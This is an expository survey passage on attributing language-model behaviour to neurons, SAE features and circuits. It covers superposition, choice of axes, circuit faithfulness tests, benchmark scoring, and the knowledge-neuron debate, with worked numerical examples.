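Arora and colleagues found a case of this ambiguity when they gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They scored the neurons on every sum and looked for neurons whose scores depended on the last digit of the answer. Neuron 10436 in layer 28 almost always had a higher score when the answer ended in 7. An automatic system had described the neuron as responding to years such as 2017 or 1797 in texts about American presidents. Someone who read only that description might conclude that the model was using history to do arithmetic.

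The scores performed well in this experiment. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron's score separated the right sums from the others at least 90% of the time. As a check, Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which should play no part in ordinary addition, and found none that did much better than chance.

Superposition also spreads the credit for one concept over many neurons. Suppose one concept raises the output by 3 through 100 neurons that contribute 0.03 each, while another raises it by 0.5 through a single neuron. Ranking neurons by contribution puts the weaker concept's neuron first, and the top ten include only nine of the stronger concept's 100. Ablating neurons one at a time makes each of the 100 seem unimportant.

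The problem is milder when explaining one input than when explaining the whole network. In the opposite-pair example, the reading of x1 is ReLU(x1 − x2), so x2 has a weight of −1 in the reading of an unrelated concept. When x2 is 0, that weight has no effect and gets no credit. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider them a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to an account of the whole model, and say they studied scores on single examples mainly to avoid these weights.

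### The choice of axes

A neuron can also mix concepts when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. In one, the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with individual neurons.

Suppose that p is 1 if a sentence has a plural subject, q is 1 if it is in the past tense, and both are otherwise 0. One network has the hidden values h1 = p and h2 = q and the output f = 5 × h1. A second network rotates the hidden layer:

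k1 = 0.6p − 0.8q

k2 = 0.8p + 0.6q

f = 3 × k1 + 4 × k2

Multiplying out the last line gives 5p, so the two networks have the same output for every sentence. With a baseline of zero, the scores of their hidden values are:

| Sentence | Output | h1 | h2 | k1 | k2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, present | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Plural, past | 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.6 | 5.6 |
| Singular, past | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | 2.4 |

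The output does not depend on tense, but changing the tense changes the scores of k1 and k2, and in the last row both scores are far from zero although the output is 0. Gradient times activation, ablation and the Shapley value all give these same scores, because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden values.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the same rotation is possible in any layer without its own nonlinear function, as long as the next weights undo it. The residual stream of a transformer is roughly such a layer, and so is the output of an MLP layer after the projection. Their coordinates are not special, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to represent a concept.

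A function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. If both networks apply a ReLU to their hidden values, the first still gives 5 for a plural sentence in the past tense. In the second, k1 is −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 4 × 1.4 = 5.6. The rotation now changes the function, so the network's behaviour depends on which axes it uses. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. They say a privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron means, but does not guarantee that concepts line up with neurons.

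A ReLU neuron has an arbitrary scale. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. The product of activation and gradient stays the same, but the gradient alone becomes ten times smaller. Ranking neurons by gradient alone therefore depends partly on a scale that has no effect on the output.

### Sparse autoencoders

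If concepts don't line up with neurons, researchers can look for other directions to score. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns such directions from a model's activations. It takes a vector x from one layer and computes a much longer list of feature activations,

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are constants and g is a nonlinear function, traditionally the ReLU. A weighted sum then turns f back into an approximation of x. Training rewards a close approximation but allows only a few features to be active at once. Any of the usual methods, including SHAP, can score the features instead of the neurons.

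On the rotated network above, an ideal SAE would learn the directions (0.6, 0.8) for plural and (−0.8, 0.6) for past tense. Their activations would be p and q, and their scores would be 5 and 0 for every plural sentence. The SAE would recover both concepts, although neither coordinate represents either of them.

Real SAEs fall short of this in several ways. They only approximate x, and the part they miss also affects the output. If the plural feature had an activation of 0.9 instead of 1, it would account for only 4.5 of the 5 units, and the other 0.5 would go to an error term that nobody can interpret. A concept can also split into several narrower features that share its score. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases of a general one. A feature for plural nouns might not activate on "parents" because a feature for that word already covers it, and the plural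 feature would then score zero even in a sentence whose verb depends on the plural. Finally, SAEs have to be trained, and applying them throughout a model's own training adds a lot of computation.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for better directions without running the model. They project a neuron's weights onto the vocabulary, which gives each token a number. For neurons with one coherent meaning, a few tokens have numbers far from the rest. Their method searches for rotations of the weights using kurtosis, a statistic that measures this pattern.

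### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers moved to SAEs because they believed that neurons were too mixed to give small explanations. Arora and colleagues tested this belief by comparing how many neurons and how many SAE features it takes to reproduce one behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. They call the selected units a circuit and judge it by two numbers. Let m(M) be the full model's average logit difference between the right and the wrong verb form, and m(∅) the same quantity with every unit ablated. For a circuit C,

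circuit faithfulness = [m(only C intact) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

circuit completeness = [m(only C ablated) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Suppose the full model's difference is 5 and the fully ablated model's is 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, the completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness is good, despite the name.

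The second number, completeness, reveals backup neurons. When the output is min(1, a + b) and both neurons are at 1, a circuit containing only a has a faithfulness of 1. But when a is ablated, b keeps the output at 1, so the completeness is also 1, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

The test sentences followed four patterns, from "The parents" to longer ones such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with the distant "athlete". For each pattern, Arora and colleagues scored the units on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They took the highest-scoring units as the circuit and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs for many circuit sizes.

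When scored with integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar results. Earlier comparisons had represented neurons by their outputs, which made neurons look much worse than SAE features. The size difference fits the argument about axes, because the nonlinearity acts on the activations, while the outputs have no privileged basis. The activations' scores also had more extreme values and were spread over the layers, whereas nearly all the highest-scoring outputs were in the last two layers.

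With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, which takes gradients through a replacement model, the two were about the same size. About 200 neurons, out of 458,752 at every token position, were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The comparison favored the SAEs, because a circuit could include an error term as a single unit if its score was high enough. An error term is a whole vector, so it can carry much more information than one neuron.

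Arora and colleagues also needed much smaller circuits with MLP activations than with MLP outputs when they scored the units against a baseline of zero, without paired sentences. In Google's two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, circuits of neurons came close to circuits of SAE features even with integrated gradients.

However, the sentences in the training pairs and the 40 test pairs all come from the same four templates, so a circuit that handles them may not handle agreement in ordinary text. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

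### A question in two steps

Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons could also reveal intermediate steps by asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the same form, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Earlier work on a different model had found both steps using transcoders, whose learned features are related to those of SAEs.

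For the Dallas question, the output to explain was the sum of the five highest logits, and the method kept the 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of that sum. Arora and colleagues then picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some of the labels are loose. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

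Multiplying a group's activations by factors between −4 and 4 could change the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

Arora and colleagues took a single neuron from the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on each of the 50 questions. For more than half of the questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". One neuron can therefore have a large and consistent effect on a specific step.

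The rest of the circuit is less certain. The 23 neurons were selected using their descriptions, and the roles of the other 234 are unknown. The factor for each group could also be chosen freely from a wide range, which makes it easier to find one that has the expected effect. A stricter test would choose the groups and factors using some of the questions and test them on the others.

### Groups of neurons that work together

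Choosing neurons by hand is impractical for more than a few behaviours. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, let the scores do the grouping. They looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly receive high scores on the same prompts, without deciding beforehand which behaviours to study. The procedure has four steps:

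1. Run the model on ten million prompts. At the last token of each, score every neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the top prediction's log-probability, and keep the five highest in each layer.
2. Count how often each pair of neurons appears together, and connect those that do so far more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Use a standard clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network of connections into communities of at most 128 neurons.
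4. Test the communities by ablation on another ten million prompts.

Shilov and colleagues checked the scores against an earlier study that had found 28 addition neurons in layer 18 by a different and much more laborious method. Those neurons also help with questions about hours, months and weekdays. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer included 17 of the 28 for plain addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty random neurons out of the layer's 14,336 would usually include none. The scores missed 11 of the 28 addition neurons, although the earlier study's list may not be exactly right either.

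To pass the tests, a community must meet three conditions based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation, which is 0 if the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. Removing the community must change the predictions substantially, and so must removing the MLP layers it belongs to. But keeping only the community in those layers must leave the predictions almost unchanged.

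One community of six neurons in six layers promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", ablating the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while keeping them and ablating nearly all of the other 86,010 neurons in those layers gave 0.053. The six neurons mostly do the same job. With only the community intact in its layers, removing any one member made almost no difference, removing the two most important gave a mean divergence of 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. Other communities lack this redundancy. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

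The experiment also shows how much the gradient adds. In a smaller run, communities built from the scores explained something about 9.9% of the prompts. Ranking neurons by the gradient alone gave 6.3%, and ranking them by activation alone gave 2.7%, about the same as the 2.9% for communities with shuffled members.

In the main run, at least one community passed all three conditions on 10.3% of the prompts. That is modest, because a community could pass by explaining the contribution of a single layer. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that covered at least 12 layers. A language model classified 42% of the communities as completing common phrases, 20% as mostly suppressing a particular word, and less than 4% as either retrieving facts or computing.

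The method may account for some of the missing coverage. It considers only the last token, so it cannot find neurons that read the numbers in a sum at earlier positions. Each run of the clustering algorithm also assigns a neuron to at most one community, although a neuron in superposition may belong to several. Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at six levels of detail, which allows some overlap between communities.

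### Neurons that are always active

Seventeen neurons were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of the prompts. Shilov and colleagues left them out of the communities and kept them intact when testing whether a community is enough. Arora and colleagues had excluded 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in every dataset and at many positions. Three of the four always-active neurons that Shilov and colleagues name in the example about "an" are also among Arora and colleagues' 12.

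These neurons' high scores are not necessarily mistakes. With a baseline of zero, a neuron that is strongly active on every input can get credit for every prediction, even though it doesn't help explain why the model made one prediction rather than another. Using a similar prompt as the baseline would remove most of that credit.

### Filters, heads and layers

Larger units avoid some of these problems. In the rotated network, the scores of k1 and k2 depend on the axes, but their sum is always 5p, the same as for h1 and h2. A score for a whole layer is therefore the same whichever axes the layer uses. Larger units are also faster to test. Llama 3.1 8B has about a thousand attention heads, so at the speed Liu and colleagues measured, ablating each head once would take a little over a minute for one prompt, compared with almost nine hours for all the MLP neurons.

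The choice of scoring method can also matter less. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on a benchmark whose units are attention heads and MLP layers, and compared it with the benchmark's published results for other methods. They used five tasks, including arithmetic and completing sentences with the right name. The benchmark's error measure is 0 if circuits of every size behave like the full model, and random scores give 0.74. RelP and ordinary attribution patching both averaged 0.08 when they scored the connections between units.

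Scoring larger units loses detail. You can't tell from a layer's score of 5 whether the network used the plural or the tense. If one group of neurons in a layer raises the output by 4 and another lowers it by 4, the layer scores zero, the same as a layer that has no effect. Attention heads can also be polysemantic, so a head's score can be as ambiguous as a neuron's.

In image networks, a convolutional filter is a good compromise for the unit of attribution. Its activations should mean roughly the same thing at every location, and the ReLU gives it a privileged axis. However, a single score for the filter doesn't show where in the image it mattered, and positive contributions in one place can cancel negative ones in another.

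Merging some neurons into one unit can change the Shapley values of the others. If a network outputs 1 only when at least two of three neurons are intact, each neuron scores 1/3 as a separate player. If a researcher treats the first two as one unit, that unit can produce the output without the third neuron, so it scores 1 and the third neuron scores 0, even though the network itself has not changed.

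## Tests of neuron scores by intervention

The most direct way to check the scores is to change the units and measure the effect on the output. A researcher ranks the units by score, ablates them or swaps in their values from another prompt, and compares the ranking with the measured effects.

One way to test neuron scores is to change one unit at a time and correlate the scores with the effects. The other is to keep only the k highest-scoring units, swap all the others, and measure how much of the behaviour remains as k grows.

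The two tests can favour different rankings. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b) + 0.1c + 0.1d, and all four neurons are 1 on the prompt, giving an output of 1.2, and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Swapping a or b alone to its counterfactual value changes nothing, because the other keeps the first term at 1. Swapping c or d lowers the output by 0.1, so ranking by single effects puts c and d on top. Keeping only those two leaves an output of 0.2, while keeping only a leaves 1. Integrated gradients, with all four neurons moving together, gives a and b 1/2 each and c and d 0.1 each. This ranking does badly when neurons are swapped one at a time but well when only the top-ranked neurons are kept.

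### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) standardises the second test. It covers 12 combinations of a language model and a task, with models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B and tasks that include completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt comes with a second prompt that has a different right answer. The units are attention heads and MLP blocks, or the connections between them.

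Let m(k) be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the partner's answer when the top k of N units keep their own values and the rest take their values from the partner prompt. The benchmark computes circuit faithfulness with these swapped values in place of averages:

F(k) = [m(k) − m(0)] / [m(N) − m(0)]

The test measures F at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the units, joins the points with straight lines, and takes the area under the curve. A ranking whose circuits match the full model at every size scores about 1.

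*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out two flaws in this score. One is that F has no upper limit. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 and the fully swapped model's is −3. A circuit that leaves out every unit working against the right answer might reach 15, which gives F = (15 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 3. That circuit exaggerates the model's behaviour instead of reproducing it, and its high F can offset low values at sizes where the circuit fails.

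The other flaw is that large circuits dominate the area. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the units take up half of the curve's width, while those with less than 10% take up only a tenth. A ranking that achieves nothing until 10% and is perfect from 20% onwards scores 0.85, while one that needs only 0.1% of the units scores just under 1. Even a random order scores about 0.25, because its circuits do almost nothing until they contain half of the units, and F then climbs to 1, adding a triangle of area ½ × 0.5 × 1.

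Their alternative, compactness, is the share of prompts on which the right answer still scores higher than the partner's answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%, and the result cannot exceed 1.

### Learning the ranking

Most attribution methods compute scores by a formula and then hope that the ranking passes such a test. Matryoshka Attribution trains the ranking on the test itself. The name refers to nested Russian dolls, because each circuit contains all the smaller ones. The network's weights stay fixed, and each unit has one score, which starts at 0. Every training step works as follows:

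1. Draw a random circuit size k and a random pair of prompts.
2. Add the same constant to every score and pass the results through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Choose the constant so that these keep-weights add up to k.
3. Run the model with each unit set to a mixture of its own value and its value on the partner prompt, in proportion to its keep-weight.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model prefers the right answer more strongly.

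The example network has only two hidden neurons, so k is always 1 and the weights w1 and w2 start at 1/2. The mixed values are h1 = 1 − w1 and h2 = w2, so the output is w1 + w2, which is 1 however the weight is divided. Training therefore leaves the two scores equal, as they were under conductance. If the output were 1 − h1 + 3 × h2, it would equal w1 + 3 × w2 under the mixture. Moving weight to h2 would raise the output, so training would raise the score of h2 and lower that of h1 by the same amount.

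The scores only rank the units. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the scores lack the summing property, and the impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients does not cover them. With ordinary gradient descent, though, the first update is on average an integrated gradient that gives extra weight to the middle of the path, minus its average over all units. In later steps, the model runs with some units mostly kept and others mostly swapped, so the gradients reflect how the units work in a partial circuit.

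A single ranking of units could work poorly if the best small circuit were not part of the best larger one. Arora and colleagues tried two older mask-learning methods, which train a separate mask for each circuit size. On average, 90% of the units in a smaller circuit also appeared in the larger one with one method, and 97% with the other, so a single ranking loses little.

### What the benchmark results show

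Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The Matryoshka entry ranks connections between components, not neurons. Its score means that many of its circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does.

Arora and colleagues also compared rankings of attention heads and MLP blocks. These are the average area scores over the 12 combinations, on validation data:

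| Ranking by | Area score |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 0.25 |
| Restoring one component in a fully swapped run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| Swapping one component in an intact run | 1.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| GIM | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 |

The researchers who proposed the winning method also tuned and ran most of its competitors, which leaves room for doubt about the comparison. Their tuning did help the competitors, though. Increasing the number of steps from 5 to 10 raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.82 to 1.30. Without training the ranking, their own method scored 1.33, about the same as the best gradient methods, so its lead comes from that training.

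The effect of swapping one component can be measured exactly, but ranking components by it does worse than ranking them by ten-step integrated gradients. A likely reason is that other components can back up the one that was swapped, as in the example with a and b. Ranking components by the effect of restoring each one alone is hardly better than chance, probably because one component rarely has any effect when all the others it works with have the wrong values.

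RelP scored 0.25 on the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, no better than a random order. This is surprising because its scores had correlated almost perfectly with activation patching in the same model. The version tested here froze the attention pattern, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had not done in their correlation test. When Arora and colleagues let gradients pass through the queries and keys, the score rose to 1.41. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same change lowered the score from 1.11 to 0.41, so neither version is safe to use without a check.

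Much of the difference between strong and weak methods comes from how they rank MLP blocks. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka Attribution did but ranked the blocks very differently. The stronger methods, including AttnLRP and the real swaps, ranked both much as it did. This is consistent with attribution patching's trouble with the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. If a ranking puts one indispensable block near the bottom, every circuit too small to include that block fails, and the area score stays close to 0.25 however well the ranking orders the heads.

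To test single neurons, Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, treated each MLP neuron at each token position as a unit, and added tasks on verb agreement and arithmetic. The methods had roughly equal budgets of up to 5,000 backward passes. Matryoshka Attribution had the highest area score with neurons, as with every other kind of unit. On compactness, it was ahead of integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and slightly behind for others. Sampling small circuits more often during training put it ahead on compactness too, but lowered its area score.

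Training was also harder with neurons. Adam, a standard training algorithm, divides each score's update by the typical size of that score's gradient, so an unimportant neuron's score can move as fast as an important one's. With Adam's default settings, the learned ranking did worse on compactness than integrated gradients. This changed when Arora and colleagues increased a constant in Adam that limits the effect of the division.

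The learned ranking also describes a whole task. It can show which neurons the model needs for addition in general, but explaining its answer to a particular prompt still requires scores for that prompt.

### SHAP scores for sparse autoencoder features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used the one-unit-at-a-time test, with the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small as the units. They trained two probes, small classifiers that predict whether a film review is positive or negative from the features' activations at the last token, and used attribution methods to explain the probes' outputs. One probe was linear, and the other read 116 selected features and had a hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons.

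For the interventions, they raised one feature's activation at the last token and let GPT-2 finish its computation. They measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". They compared the size of this change with the size of the feature's average score, and the direction of the change with the score's sign. The table shows the rank correlations over the 116 features:

| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
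|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Small network | Gradient times change from baseline | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the correlations of 0.26 and above remained significant after correction for the number of tests. None of the results held in a separate check with random sets of 20 features. The three methods still agreed with one another on the small network, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that their scores are faithful.

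That conclusion is sound, but the experiment shows little about SHAP, because the scores explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2. A feature may help the probe because it tends to accompany positive reviews, even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". A correct explanation of the probe would then give the feature a high score, but intervening on it would have no effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design on purpose, to judge the scores by the system that people want to understand. To separate errors in SHAP from differences between the probe and GPT-2, one could attribute GPT-2's logit difference to the features, or measure the interventions' effect on the probe.

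The result for direction also has a simpler explanation. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly due to chance. A feature with a weight of 2 that averages 0.30 in the test sentences and 0.25 in the background scores 0.1. With a different background sample that averaged 0.35, it would score −0.1. Deep SHAP's scores for the small network also cancel when averaged, because swapping a sentence with its background sentence reverses the sign of every score.

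Averaging signed scores was therefore bound to lose the direction of the effect, while the probe's weights, which don't change sign with the sample, predicted it fairly well. Scores for single sentences avoid the cancellation of positive and negative values. Among the features active in a sentence, they correlated weakly with the direction of the effect, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the small network. The averaged scores did worse, with negative correlations in the same test.

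Xie and Al-Moubayed also built pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. In 100 pairs, they deleted the only sentiment word, and in another 100 they appended a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They then tested whether the features whose activations had changed scored higher than random features. SHAP ranked a changed feature above a random one 79% of the time for insertions (an AUROC of 0.79), but only 52% of the time for deletions, which is close to chance. GPT-2's logit difference nevertheless moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs.

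Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. The baseline may matter as well. They scored the edited sentence against ordinary background sentences. A feature for the deleted word is probably inactive in the edited sentence and usually inactive in the background sentences too, so it gets almost no score, just as h1 in the example network gets none with a baseline of zero. Using the original sentence as the background would fix this, but they avoided it because the scores would then follow the changes in activation almost by definition.

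For insertions, the average SHAP scores also reached 0.79, even though they are the same for every sentence. The method could therefore do well on this test without tracing the particular word inserted.

### When two methods agree

Methods often agree because they share an assumption. Gradient times input and the basic relevance rule give identical scores in the example network, and both miss the contribution of h1. For Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times change from baseline are the same formula, so they must agree perfectly.

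Disagreement between methods can be just as uninformative. Deep SHAP and integrated gradients also give the same scores when the network has one hidden ReLU layer and both use the same baseline. Their disagreement on the small network, where their scores had a correlation of 0.62, must therefore come almost entirely from the baselines. Deep SHAP scored each sentence against 100 others separately, while integrated gradients used the average of those 100.

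In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia 1B, a 16-layer language model, chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They scored the neurons with RelP, using a baseline of zero, and checked the ranking with eight-step integrated gradients. The two lists shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, but the researchers did not rely on this agreement.

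Neuron rankings are less stable further down. Yao and colleagues compared two versions of RelP, one of which blocked the gradient from passing through other MLP layers. The two versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. Their agreement at the top is a reason to test those neurons first, but not to trust the rest of the ranking.

They therefore treated the scores as hypotheses and tested them by intervening on sets of neurons, using the same model and output that the scores explained. G is the average log-probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. Necessity is the share of G lost when mean ablation removes the set. Sufficiency is the share of the full change in preference between a sentence and its partner that comes from swapping only the set's activations.

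The final circuit had 18 neurons and one attention head. Ablating it reduced G from 3.48 to 0.76, so its necessity was (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78%. G was −3.48 on the partner sentences. Swapping the circuit's values moved G from 3.48 to −2.29, so its sufficiency was (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83%. Intervening on all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the same layers and positions, together with the head, gave a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%.

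The head accounts for most of this, with a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68% on its own. There is also separate evidence for the neurons, since about 31 of the top-ranked ones at the subject's position were enough to bring both measures to at least 50%. Early in training, when the model already chose the right verb nearly every time, reaching that threshold took about 555 neurons.

Yao and colleagues did some of the selection by hand. They added a few candidates from another method to RelP's list and dropped three neurons because removing them made little difference. The remaining 18 all ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients. The circuit also worked on 80 sentences based on Wikipedia text, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%, but it failed when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb. These tests show that the top-ranked neurons matter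 as a group, but not whether the fifth neuron matters more than the thirtieth.

### The knowledge-neuron dispute

A neuron can pass an intervention test and still not have the role its discoverers describe. The best-known argument about this began with *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), by Damai Dai and colleagues. They gave BERT sentences that state a fact, such as the capital of a country, with the answer blanked out. They scored the MLP neurons using integrated gradients with a zero baseline and kept about four neurons per fact, those that scored highly across several wordings of it. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by roughly 30% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about as much. They concluded that such neurons express stored facts, and tried to edit facts by changing the neurons' weights.

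In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a network shows where to edit it. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name and then restores hidden states to see which ones bring the answer back. Editing a fact in the layers that tracing picked out worked no better than editing it in other layers. This undermines the assumption that the place with the largest causal effect is the best place to edit. It does not show that Dai and colleagues' neuron scores were wrong, because Hase and colleagues used a different method and studied whole layers.

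In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Jingcheng Niu and colleagues applied the neuron method to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these", and found neurons with effects similar to those reported for facts. Suppressing these neurons shifted the model's probabilities, but often too little to change its preferred answer. Niu and colleagues argued that the neurons hold patterns that favour certain words, not knowledge, and that an account of factual recall has to include attention.

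Later work supports parts of both positions. Yamamoto and colleagues found that small sets of neurons for cultural knowledge can have specific effects on what a model gets right. But few of the neuron communities that Shilov and colleagues found seemed to retrieve facts, although their method would miss facts recalled before the last token.

The subject-verb agreement circuit in Pythia 1B supports the claims of Niu and colleagues about both grammar and attention. Ten of its neurons act at the subject and respond mainly to plurals. An attention head then carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the end of the sentence, where eight more neurons make verb forms more or less likely. Ablating the head alone removes two-thirds of the model's preference for the right verb, even though the head only moves information already computed at the subject.
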